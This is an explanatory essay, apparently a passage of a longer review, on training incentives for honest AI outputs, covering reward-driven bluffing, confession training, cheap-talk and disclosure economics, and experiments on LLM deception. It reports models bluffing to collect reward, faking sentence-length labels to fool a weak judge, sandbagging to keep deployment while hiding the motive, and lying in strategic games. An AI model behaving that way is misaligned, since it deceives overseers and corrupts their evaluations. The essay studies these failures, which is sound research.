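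When a function has a bug, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" always receives a reward of b. A model that looks for a failing input receives r only if it finds one, which happens with probability p, so its expected reward is pr. Training should favour honesty when pr is greater than b. Before this training, one of the models succeeded on 73.5 per cent of its attempts, so with b at 1, r would have to be above 1.36 to make the attempt worthwhile for that model.

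Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on code, on logic puzzles, and on school mathematics problems where the answer that always earns a reward is "I don't know". When pr started above b, no run ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Runs that started well below the threshold generally did end that way, but some that started just below it recovered, because the model got better at finding valid proofs before bluffs replaced its attempts. To check this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the start but nothing extra for improvement. Every control run below the threshold collapsed into bluffing.

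In this setup the bluff always earns b, so only the honest answer's reward can rise during training. In Cundy and Gleave's setup the reward for lying could rise too, as the policy found lies that the detector missed. That difference probably explains why the same kind of calculation succeeds in one experiment and fails in the other.

Raising the reward for honesty too far can produce false answers. When pr was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct functions buggy, because training on buggy functions had made them more likely to give that answer for any function.

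The order of training also matters. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model on the logic puzzles with a high reward for honest answers, then cut the reward to a level where pr, at the original model's p, was 0.92 of b. In three runs the model stayed at least 67 per cent honest. When they trained the same model at that level from the start, its honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and was still at most 47 per cent after 160 steps. On simpler puzzles, a classifier they had fitted before training could still identify the right answer from the activations of a model that had collapsed into bluffing.

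### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get honest reports from a model without penalising the conduct it reports. After the model answers, a developer message asks for a second output, the confession. In it the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for reporting it.

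OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. The Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter reports that confession training made up a quarter of the process. On tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported must be higher. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of cases, for instance, it would have left 22 per cent of its violations unreported.

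*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the method could work even if the judge of confessions is easy to fool. Suppose a model faces a hard programming task. An honest attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the evaluator, so training favours the trick. The model then has to write a confession, and a false one also has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the judge. A true confession can point to the trick itself, and if the judge accepts it more than 50 per cent of the time, it earns more reward on average than a false one.

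In general, a model gets more reward on average by confessing honestly when the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false one. The judge need not be reliable, and no one has to punish lying, because a model that lies has a lower chance of reward. Barak and colleagues expect judges to accept true confessions more often because describing a trick is easier than solving the original problem, and confirming one stated fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

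The problem with relying on the average detection rate can arise here too, because the comparison has to hold for the most convincing false confession the policy could write. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues described a case where it fails, in which a model has subtly tampered with a measurement. If the model confesses only to minor faults, the judge has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing. If it explains the tampering, the judge has a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as inaccurate. Hiding the tampering is therefore more likely to succeed.

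The researchers replied that they were exploring ways to give the judge more computing time than the policy, and were adding a heavy penalty for confessions that leave out tampering. By the reader's figures, the penalty would have to be about 49 times the reward for an accepted confession, because the judge would so rarely apply it. Extra computing time may help more than the penalty if it makes the judge better at noticing tampering and following an explanation of it.

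### A judge that could not count

Barak and colleagues tested the argument by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. In one task the model had to write a letter from a chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, whatever their real length. The judge got worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly every failure. In its confession about the letter, the model wrote that its first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

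This is good evidence that a judge too weak to assess an answer can still be strong enough to reward a true report about it. It does not show how much the confession training contributed, because the researchers did not run the task without that training. A model that had learned the trick might have described it accurately anyway when asked.

In other tests, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training changed little where the model had done nothing wrong. Where it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to say only that it was unsure. One exception was a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The test warned the model that a score above 50 per cent would stop its deployment, and after training its confessions were less likely to count as full admissions.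 In most of the doubtful cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay under the limit, which a developer checking for sandbagging would need to know.

Confessions also work less well when the model is mistaken, because a reward for honesty cannot make it report an error it has not detected. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from errors the model had not detected.

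An independent small-scale reproduction of the word-count task points to the same limit. It used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and a program that counted the words and rewarded confessions for matching the count. After 100 training steps, the confessions were more accurate, but 81 per cent of the answers still contained false counts. The trick did not appear by itself at this scale, so the prompt had to ask for the counts, and the model may have believed some of them. In a separate test on several models, asking each one to number every word before reporting removed most of the wrong confessions, which suggests that the models were failing to check their work more than hiding anything. Confessions stayed honest when the prompt mentioned a demanding reviewer, but honest reports of failure dropped to about 3 per cent when the prompt told the model to claim full compliance.

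### Easier truths or no conflict of interest

Confession training gives the model no reason to lie to protect its main reward, and it makes true reports more likely to be rewarded than false ones. The table shows the effect of each change when a model has cheated, its answer has earned 1, and an accepted confession earns another 1. Each cell gives the total reward for a true confession, then for a false one.

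| | Judge accepts 90% of true confessions and 50% of false ones | Judge accepts 50% of both |
|---|---|---|
| Admission leaves the main reward alone | 1.9, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Admission forfeits the main reward | 0.9, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |

Honesty earns more than lying only in the first cell. If admission does not affect the main reward but the judge cannot tell true confessions from false ones, the model has no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. If the judge can tell them apart but admission forfeits the main reward, lying still earns more. OpenAI's theory of confessions therefore needs both a judge that can tell true confessions from false ones and a main reward that admission does not affect. Its experiments used only the arrangement in the first row.

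The results so far may not test the theory very well, because GPT-5 Thinking already wrote fairly good confessions before confession training. When the researchers examined its errors, they found no deliberate omissions before or after the training. The training may have made the reports more thorough without removing much lying, because there was little to remove. A better test would start with a model that lies in its confessions.

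Researchers at Anthropic tried something close to this. They took models that had learned to lie, or whose prompt gave them a reason to lie, and had them produce a specially marked output that earned reward only for honesty. The models repeated their lies in the marked output. None of the versions tried did better than training the model to be honest in ordinary conversation, which raised average honesty from 27 to 52 per cent across five tests. Removing the conflict of interest from one output was evidently not enough, because the models carried over what they had learned elsewhere. Self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to admit factual mistakes, has had some success. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that models trained this way went on to disclose hidden objectives.

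*Split Personality Training* trains an honest reporter as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model answers. Training the reporter therefore cannot change the main model's answers, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights that produce them. But the reporter runs on top of the main model, so it could inherit a tendency to lie.

Developers could also bring back the conflict of interest. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away the behaviour they reveal. Doing so would move training to the second row of the table, where a model that cheated gets more reward by hiding it. Developers could instead use confessions to find and repair faults in the test. That would reduce the reward for later cheating without lowering the reward for the answer that the model confessed to.

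## Second view: costless messages are as honest as interests are shared

Confession training works partly because confessions don't affect the model's main reward, so the model has no reward to protect by lying. The second view generalises this to any sender and receiver. If they want the same thing, the sender has no reason to lie, even when messages are costless and nobody can check them. If their interests differ slightly, the receiver can still learn something, but less as the difference grows. This claim comes from a formal model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which founded the economic theory of cheap talk.

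### An adviser with a commission

Suppose a client asks an adviser how good a business plan is. The plan's quality s lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the adviser can see it. The client then invests a share a of their savings. The best share for the client is s, and the client's loss is (a − s)². The adviser earns a commission and would like the client to invest a little more than s, so the adviser's loss is (a − s − b)². The bias b is the distance between the action the sender (the adviser) wants and the one that is best for the receiver (the client).

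Suppose the bias b is 0.05. If the client believed exact figures, an adviser who saw a plan worth 0.30 would say 0.35. A client who expected this would subtract 0.05, and the adviser would then do better by saying 0.40. Exact figures therefore cannot stay informative in equilibrium, however small the bias.

Coarse messages can be honest even when an adviser would like to exaggerate slightly. Suppose the adviser says only "weak", "fair" or "strong", each word stands for a range of qualities, and the client invests the midpoint of the range. The adviser can't exaggerate slightly, because the next word up may raise the investment by far more than the adviser wants.

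The ranges have to be the right size for this to work. Call the cuts between them t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 and the last cut at 1. An adviser whose plan lies exactly on a cut must be indifferent between the two neighbouring words, so the investment the adviser wants, tᵢ + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

tᵢ + b = ½ [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

Rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

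so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. The lowest range has a positive length only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1

The adviser can credibly use at most N messages, where N is the largest whole number that satisfies this condition. Dean (2017) works through the same derivation in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, with the bias on the receiver's side. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions about what the two parties want.

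With b at 0.05, three ranges give 0.6 on the left-hand side and four give 1.2, so the adviser can use three.

| Message | Quality of the plan | Client invests |
|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Fair" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Strong" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

An adviser with a plan worth 0.45 would like the client to invest 0.50. The client invests 0.30 on hearing "fair" and 0.73 on hearing "strong". Since 0.30 is closer to 0.50, the adviser truthfully says "fair". The client's average loss is the variance remaining within the ranges, which is the sum of their cubed lengths divided by 12, or about 0.016. Without any message, the client would invest 0.5 every time and lose 0.083 on average.

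The vagueness also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is the client's loss plus b², or about 0.018 in this case. If reports were exact and believed, the adviser's loss would fall to 0.0025. The adviser would therefore gladly make a binding promise of honesty before seeing the plan, if that were possible. After seeing the plan, however, the adviser would want to shade the figure, and the client knows this.

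The adviser can use fewer ranges as the bias b grows, seven at b = 0.01 but only two at b = 0.12. Using two ranges requires 4b to be less than 1, so once b reaches 1/4 the adviser's messages convey no information. At b = 1/4, an adviser with a worthless plan wants the client to invest 0.25. That is equally far from 0, which the client would invest if told the plan was worthless, and 0.5, which the client would invest with no information. No adviser therefore gains by admitting bad news.

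### Vague before false

In this model, then, a mild conflict of interest first makes the adviser's messages less detailed. Every plan the adviser calls "strong" is strong, and a client who knows the adviser's habits holds correct beliefs on average. Good news loses more detail than bad news. "Weak" places a plan within a range 0.133 wide, while "strong" leaves a range four times as wide. Bad news can be precise because it is believable from someone who would prefer to give good news.

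An experimenter can use this to tell whether a model is vague because of a conflict of interest or because of ignorance. A model that cannot judge business plans should be about equally vague about good and bad ones. A model rewarded for encouragement should describe the faults of poor plans in detail, but describe the merits of plans above the middle of the range only in general terms.

The words are a matter of convention, and Dean points out that the adviser could use the names of football teams instead. A plan worth 0.47 counts as "strong" in the table although it is below average. A client who knows the code loses nothing, but a newcomer who takes "strong" in its ordinary sense will invest too much.

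An equilibrium also exists for each smaller number of ranges, down to a single range, which is babbling. Babbling is possible even with identical interests, as in the guessing game at the start. Training can get stuck in the same way. If raters give confident and hesitant answers the same score, a model gets no reward for matching its confidence to its accuracy. Its expressions of confidence then contain little information, and raters have no reason to start using them.

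Economists have looked for reasons to expect the informative equilibrium anyway. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that before the sender learns the state, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most ranges. Navin Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* studies senders who can also signal by throwing money away. As the amount they can throw away shrinks to zero, the equilibria that survive his test converge on the most informative one. This is a reason to expect informative talk among players who reason about each other's motives, but a training algorithm that only reinforces what scored well might stay in the uninformative equilibrium.

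How much information gets through also depends on noise in the channel. According to *Noisy talk*, a later paper, a little noise can make both parties better off at almost every level of bias. Suppose b is 0.3, at which a perfect channel carries no information, and one "strong" message in ten reaches the client as "weak". Because the client has to allow for these mistakes, it responds less harshly to "weak" and invests 0.27. This is close to the 0.30 that an adviser with a worthless plan wants, so an adviser with a plan worth less than about 0.12 will admit that it is weak. The client's average loss drops from 0.083 to 0.070.

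### What the view claims about training

In training, the policy takes the adviser's place, and the bias is the distance between the response that earns the most reward and the one that would serve the receiver best. Developers who want honest outputs should therefore bring the reward closer to what the receiver needs. The client's average loss is roughly b/3 for any bias b below 1/4, so it falls steadily as the bias shrinks. Halving the bias from 0.05 to 0.025 cuts the loss from 0.016 to 0.008.

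The best argument for aligning the reward with the receiver's interests is that it works on lies nobody has thought of. Cundy and Gleave found that penalties fail against lies the detector misses. If the reward matches the receiver's interests, lying never earns more reward than telling the truth in any state, so it matters less how many lies a checker could catch.

A developer could estimate the bias by having the reward model score assessments of plans whose quality is already known. If the score for a plan worth 0.50 is highest when the assessment puts it at 0.55, the bias is 0.05. The analogy with Crawford and Sobel's game is imperfect, because the sender in that game cares about what the receiver does after interpreting the message, whereas a reward model usually scores the text itself. If the reward model never learns to correct for overstatement, the policy gets the highest score by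 writing 0.55. It then overstates the plan's quality outright, without the vagueness that a receiver's suspicion would produce.

Aligning the reward is also hard when the evaluator cannot recognise a good answer. A rater may want the truth and still score a persuasive mistake above it, and in the model's terms that rater has a bias. So on this view, honesty depends on the interests reflected in the scores, whatever the raters intended.

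### When lying costs a little

Cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, is an extreme case. Auditors sometimes catch false reports, falsifying accounts takes work, and many people dislike lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's game. If the adviser claims that a plan worth s is worth c, the adviser's payoff falls by k(c − s)², where a larger k means a heavier penalty.

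Suppose the client can work out the true quality from the claim. An adviser who imitates the claim made for a slightly better plan gets slightly more investment, which is worth 2b per unit of quality. The larger claim also costs more, at a rate of 2k(c − s) multiplied by the slope of the claim. The adviser has no reason to move only when the two are equal, so the slope must satisfy

dc/ds = b / [k(c − s)]

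Since the slope is positive, c must be above s, so the adviser always exaggerates. With b at 0.05 and k at 0.25, an adviser with a plan worth 0.30 claims 0.48. The client expects the exaggeration and invests 0.30. An adviser who truthfully claimed 0.30 would do worse, because the client would think the plan was worth only 0.14. The exaggeration deceives nobody, but the adviser bears its cost every time, as workers bear the cost of education in Spence's market.

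Claims eventually reach the top of the scale, so in this example advisers with plans worth more than about 0.80 all claim 1, and the client invests 0.90. Below 0.80, every claim reveals the plan's exact quality. The client's average loss is therefore about 0.0007, compared with 0.016 when lying costs nothing. Kartik also showed that messages stay informative for biases up to k + 1/4, which here is 0.5, twice the limit for cheap talk.

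These figures are evidence against the view's claim that checks matter little. A modest cost of lying cut the client's loss by a factor of more than twenty, while halving the bias only halved it. The cost does not have to exceed the gain from a false claim, as long as it rises with the size of the lie, so that exaggerations stay in proportion and the client can correct for them. But such a cost requires that someone sometimes learns the truth and can measure how far the claim was from it. Where nobody can, k is zero and a developer can change only the bias.

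Whether advice is worth having depends on this cost. In 2002 the economist Wouter Dessein asked whether the client would do better by letting the adviser choose the investment. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 would invest 0.05 too much, and the client would lose 0.0025, far less than the 0.016 lost through vague advice. For the uniform case, Dessein found that delegating is better whenever cheap talk can be informative. Kartik found that asking for advice is better once k reaches 1/4. People who know that their assistant is only slightly biased might therefore lose less by letting it act than by asking its opinion, unless something makes its overstatements costly.

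Credulous clients can have the same effect as a lying cost. Kartik pointed out that if a fraction q of receivers take every message at face value, the sender faces a cost with k equal to q/(1 − q), so one credulous client in five corresponds to a k of 0.25. The adviser holds back because a huge exaggeration would make these clients invest more than even the adviser wants. Suspicious clients then interpret the inflated claims correctly, but credulous ones lose money by believing them. Averaged over all users, such messages could look informative even though they mislead some users.

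### Language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight language models play the adviser. Each prompt gave the model the state to six decimal places, the bias and both payoff rules, and asked for a single message. Some prompts were neutral, some asked the model to maximise its payoff, and some stressed honesty. The study used five levels of bias and 200 states for each combination of conditions, and made 39,569 calls including later additions.

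The receiver was a statistical procedure that estimated the state from each model's own messages. The table compares how much the messages revealed with how much they would reveal in the most informative equilibrium. The scale runs from 0, where a message reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the state to within a twentieth of the range. The table leaves out one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its replies.

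| Bias | Ranges in the equilibrium | Information in the equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact report | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but still far more than they would in equilibrium. The models typically reported the state plus the bias instead of sending vague messages. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The instruction to be honest made almost no difference to how much the messages revealed.

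Hasani Balyani and colleagues call this exaggeration transparent because a receiver familiar with it can subtract the bias. That is true of their statistical receiver, which learned from the same model's messages. But a client who took the figure at face value would have invested exactly the amount that maximised the model's payoff. Reporting the state plus the bias is therefore also the most profitable lie to tell a client who believes it, and the measure of information cannot distinguish transparent exaggeration from such a lie.

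The receiver's method also made vagueness worse for the models than full disclosure. It could undo a constant exaggeration, so a model with bias b that revealed everything lost only b². At a bias of 0.12, that loss is 0.014, compared with 0.050 for a model that reported only which of the equilibrium's two ranges applied. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show what the models would do where vagueness benefits them.

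They also tested whether the models could find the equilibrium when told how many ranges it had. Four models that reason at length before answering then gave a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, and the other four almost never did. When the hint gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly corrected it, in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. The others may have been applying a textbook formula from their training data. None of the reasoning models adopted the ranges without the hint, although they correctly answered 41 of 45 questions about the two players' goals.

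### Lies about their own moves

Unlike the models in that benchmark, those in Taylor and Bergen's *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (2025) had reason to conceal something from an opponent. Each of the eight models, all since superseded, chose one of two actions and then sent the other player a message before that player chose. The prompt did not mention deception. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it named the action the model had not chosen. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

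The study varied the payoffs and the order of moves, with 144 trials per model in each condition, or about 1,150 per condition across the eight models.

| Condition | Deceptive messages |
|---|---|
| Matching Pennies: one player's gain is the other's loss | 217 |
| Stag Hunt: both do best by cooperating | 172 |
| All payoffs zero | 64 |
| Matching Pennies, but the other player has already chosen | 50 |
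| Matching Pennies, with a reminder that lying is morally wrong | 108 |

Five of the eight models lied significantly more when interests were opposed than when nothing was at stake. The same five lied less when the message came too late to matter. The only difference in that case was the prompt's description of the order of play, so these models' messages were sensitive to whether a lie could benefit the sender.

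Stag Hunt fits the second view less well. Both players can get their best outcome at once, yet only Claude Opus lied significantly less in this game than in Matching Pennies. In 164 of the 172 deceptive trials, the model announced the cooperative action but chose the safe one. If the safe choice was risk-free, as Taylor and Bergen call it, the model gained little from the false promise, although the promise could leave the other player cooperating alone. A conflict of interest does not explain this pattern well. The models may have defaulted to an agreeable message and chosen an action separately.

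Matching Pennies should produce babbling, because each player wants to mislead the other. Llama 3 70B's messages were false in 71 of 144 trials. If all of its messages named an action, that is close to the 50% rate at which they would give the other player no information. The other models lied in at most 41 trials, so their messages could have helped an opponent, much as the advisers in the benchmark revealed too much. The moral reminder reduced lying significantly in four models, and to zero in GPT-4 Turbo, but Llama 3 70B still lied 58 times.

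Taylor and Bergen also asked whether models that reason better lie more selectively. Scores on a mathematics test correlated at 0.81 with how much more often a model lied in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt. That was the only significant result of three such comparisons, and it is based on seven models.

### Talk between agents

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied the effects of two-way communication. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a two-choice game. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, one of four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before every round. The study measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next.

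Messages cut the average rate of switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. Play became significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five, all of which framed the game as a social or team situation. Agents also moved towards the action that benefits both if both choose it, and earned more.

The reduction did not grow with shared interests. It was 46 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains in any single round by defecting, and 44 points in Harmony, where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Part of it may come from odd behaviour in the models. Without messages, 92 per cent of the agents running on Qwen 2.5 7B changed their action in every round, even in games where that cost them money, and any text that broke the pattern would have counted as a success. Lorè and colleagues did not measure whether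 the messages were true, so steadier play is at most indirect evidence that the messages were credible.

### A prompted conflict and a trained one

All three studies described a conflict of interest in a prompt to a model that had already been trained, and the payoff never changed the model's weights. The experiments therefore measured habits the models had acquired elsewhere and their ability to work out what a payoff rule favours. A model that reveals too much when prompted to prefer higher investments might or might not do the same after thousands of rounds of training on that preference.

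Human behaviour is one plausible origin of the habits. In laboratory versions of Crawford and Sobel's game, people reveal less as interests diverge but still reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Kartik considers this overcommunication consistent with a cost of lying. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to be helpful, so they may begin with something like a cost of lying (a positive k). Reward could reduce it during training, and no test that only prompts the model would detect the change.

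A direct test of the second view would train copies of one model as advisers, each with a different bias built into its reward, against a receiver that re-estimates what the messages mean as training proceeds. Simulations with simple learning programs have found that messages become less informative as the bias increases, but those programs did not start with a language whose words already had meanings. If the view is right about language models, the receiver's loss should approach b/3 for a bias of b, and the policies should become vaguer about good states than about bad ones. If the loss stays near zero at a bias of 0.12, habits from earlier training have more influence than the reward. Adding a penalty that grows with the size of the error to half of the runs would show whether the bias or the penalty for lying matters more.

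## Third view: honesty comes from claims that can be checked

The third view is that honest outputs depend on evidence that a sender with a false claim does not have. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the client cannot check anything the adviser says. If the adviser hands over audited accounts, the client can trust the figures whatever commission the adviser earns, because a failing business could not have produced them.

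Evidence that can be checked comes in two forms. An index is a signal that the sender cannot fake because it is physically or causally tied to what it indicates. Verifiable disclosure is evidence that the sender can show or withhold but cannot alter.

### Signals that cannot be faked

Red deer stags roar at rivals before they fight. Resonance in the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the mouth, strengthens some frequencies of the roar, called formants. In a simple tube closed at one end, neighbouring formants are c/2L apart, where c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the tube. The spacing is about 350 hertz for a 50-centimetre tract and about 250 hertz for a 70-centimetre one. Bigger stags tend to have longer tracts, so their formants are lower and closer together.

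*The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, a paper on facial expressions that also reviews animal threats, contrasts two features of a stag's roar. Fast roaring takes energy, so a stag in poor condition can keep it up only briefly before it is too tired to fight well, which deters cheating, as in the first view. The roar's lowest formant, by contrast, correlates with body weight and is almost impossible to fake, so no deterrent is needed to stop small stags from sounding large. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper call such signals indices.

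*The Handicap Principle* traces the distinction to an early model by the biologist Magnus Enquist, who separated signals that animals choose from signals that depend on how well they can perform. In a similar case described in *Formants provide honest acoustic cues to body size in American alligators*, a funnel-web spider's weight determines how its web vibrates, so a rival can judge its strength from the vibrations.

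Asserting that a physical constraint keeps a signal honest is easier than demonstrating it. *Male Songbird Indicates Body Size with Low-Pitched Advertising Songs* notes that larger species usually have deeper calls, but that pitch can be an honest signal of size only if the same pattern holds among competing individuals. For pitch, the evidence of this came largely from frogs and toads. The evidence is broader for formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract. *Chest beats as an honest signal of body size*, a study of mountain gorillas, cites correlations between formants and body size within a growing number of species.

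Selection can also weaken the link between a call and the caller's size. Stags pull the larynx down towards the breastbone when they roar, which lengthens the vocal tract and makes them sound bigger. The larynx can't go past the breastbone, so the roar still reflects size, but a listener who assumed the tract was at its resting length would overestimate the size of every rival.

### Why sellers who can prove their quality do so

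A seller with an audit or a test certificate can choose whether to show it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions sellers cannot hide bad results by keeping quiet. He noted that his argument was essentially the same as Sanford Grossman's, which appeared in full in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it for free or say nothing. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If no seller discloses, buyers pay 3, the average. Sellers at levels 4 and 5 can then get more by proving their quality, which lowers what buyers expect from the sellers who stay silent.

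| Levels still silent | What buyers pay a silent seller | Levels that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Economists call this process unravelling. If a seller at level 1 stays silent, buyers know the quality is 1. Milgrom called the buyers' attitude extreme skepticism, because they assume a seller withholds information only when it is very unfavourable.

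His proof is shorter than the step-by-step version. Every seller can get a price equal to their true quality by proving it, so no seller accepts less. Buyers' estimates are right on average, so the average price equals the average quality, which is 3. Since no price is below the seller's quality and the averages are equal, no price can be above it either.

The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If a salesman truthfully says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer assumes that it only just meets that standard, because the salesman could have named a higher one if the product met it.

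This result is the best argument for the third view because it holds even under a conflict of interest that would make cheap talk worthless. Milgrom's salesman earns a commission on every unit, so he always wants to sell more, however bad the product is. If buyers couldn't check his claims, he would make the same claim about every product. Proof also removes most of the problem of babbling, where the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman never says anything useful. Milgrom found an equilibrium like this but rejected it because a buyer who saw precise evidence would have no reason to ignore it.

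Unravelling needs three conditions:

- The sender can prove the claim, and doing so costs little.
- The receiver knows that the sender has the information.
- The receiver treats silence as bad news.

Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, analyse the case where proving quality costs an amount c. A seller discloses only if doing so raises the price by at least c. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and only sellers below T stay silent. Buyers then pay a silent seller T/2, the average quality of that group. A seller at the cut-off does equally well either way, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. If c is 0.1, the worst fifth of sellers stay silent, and if c is 0.5, nobody discloses. The average price is the same with or without disclosure, so sellers as a group lose what they spend on proof and would be better off if they could all commit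 to silence.

Milgrom also considered a salesman who has N pieces of data and a buyer who can absorb only k of them. The salesman presents the k most favourable ones. Suppose a product has ten test results spread evenly between 0 and 100. The best three will typically be about 91, 82 and 73, with an average of 82. A sceptical buyer infers that the other seven are below 73 and estimates an overall average of about 50. A trusting buyer takes 82 as the overall average and is misled, although every result shown was genuine.

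### When silence may mean ignorance

The second condition often fails. A drug company that has published no trial results may be hiding a failure, or the trial may still be running. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye proposed this kind of uncertainty as one reason managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect future earnings.

Assume again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the seller learns it with probability λ. A seller who has learned nothing cannot prove that. Informed sellers disclose above some cut-off T and are silent below it. Silence then comes from uninformed sellers, whose average quality is ½, and from informed sellers below the cut-off, whose average is T/2. Buyers pay

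P = [ (1 − λ)·½ + λT·(T/2) ] / [ (1 − λ) + λT ]

for a silent seller's product. A seller exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between silence and proof, so P = T. Solving this gives

T = √u / (1 + √u)

where u is 1 − λ, the probability that the seller is uninformed.

| Probability that the seller is informed | Informed sellers are silent below | How often buyers meet silence | Share of silences that hide information |
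|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | Almost never | – |

As more sellers become informed, silence gets rarer and fewer sellers can use it to hide what they know, but any given silence is more likely to be concealment. Even when only one seller in a hundred is ignorant, the worst 9 per cent of informed sellers can stay silent because buyers may take them for ignorant.

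An uninformed seller's product is worth 0.5 on average but sells for 0.41 when half of sellers are informed, and for 0.24 when nine in ten are. So a buyer cannot punish concealment without also punishing sellers who really don't know.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same difficulty with witnesses. Its example is Alberto Gonzales, the US attorney general who repeatedly told senators in 2007 that he could not recall events around the dismissal of several prosecutors. His listeners were unsure what had happened and also how much he knew about it. The paper argues that unravelling no longer works when listeners have this second uncertainty.

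Smith adds that real managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict. He suggests that some fear lawsuits if they disclose it late, and others want a reputation for being forthcoming. The basic model leaves out these drawbacks of staying silent.

### Receivers who are not sceptical enough

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the third condition in a simple laboratory game. Senders with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable, so unravelling was incomplete. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders withheld information, at least when they got no repeated feedback.

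In the five-level example, a little trust is enough to make buyers overpay. If they pay 2.4 instead of 1 when a seller stays silent, sellers at levels 1 and 2 both keep quiet. Those sellers' average quality is 1.5, so buyers overpay by 0.9, even though no seller has lied or made a mistake.

Feedback seems to matter because an omission contains no visible error. A buyer may later discover that a seller's claim was false, but may never connect an undisclosed defect with the seller's silence. Raters who compare chatbot answers often don't know what an answer left out. When they don't, a reward model fitted to their choices will probably score omissions too generously, and training will then favour leaving things out.

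### Proofs, tests and quotations

Language models can supply several kinds of verifiable evidence, and each settles a narrower question than it may appear to.

| Evidence | What a check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, written in a language that a program can check | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement is the one the user meant |
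| Passing tests | The code gives the expected results on those inputs | Other inputs, and whether the model altered the tests |
| Quotation from a source | The source contains those words | Whether they support the claim, and what other sources say |

A formal proof is the closest parallel to the audited accounts. The proof checker's verdict does not depend on how confident or fluent the surrounding text is, and a longer or more technical proof gets no extra credit. But requiring proof for one kind of claim can shift misleading outputs to claims that remain unproved. Bottman and Oblomkov's models, for example, bluffed with the verdict "correct", which needed no evidence.

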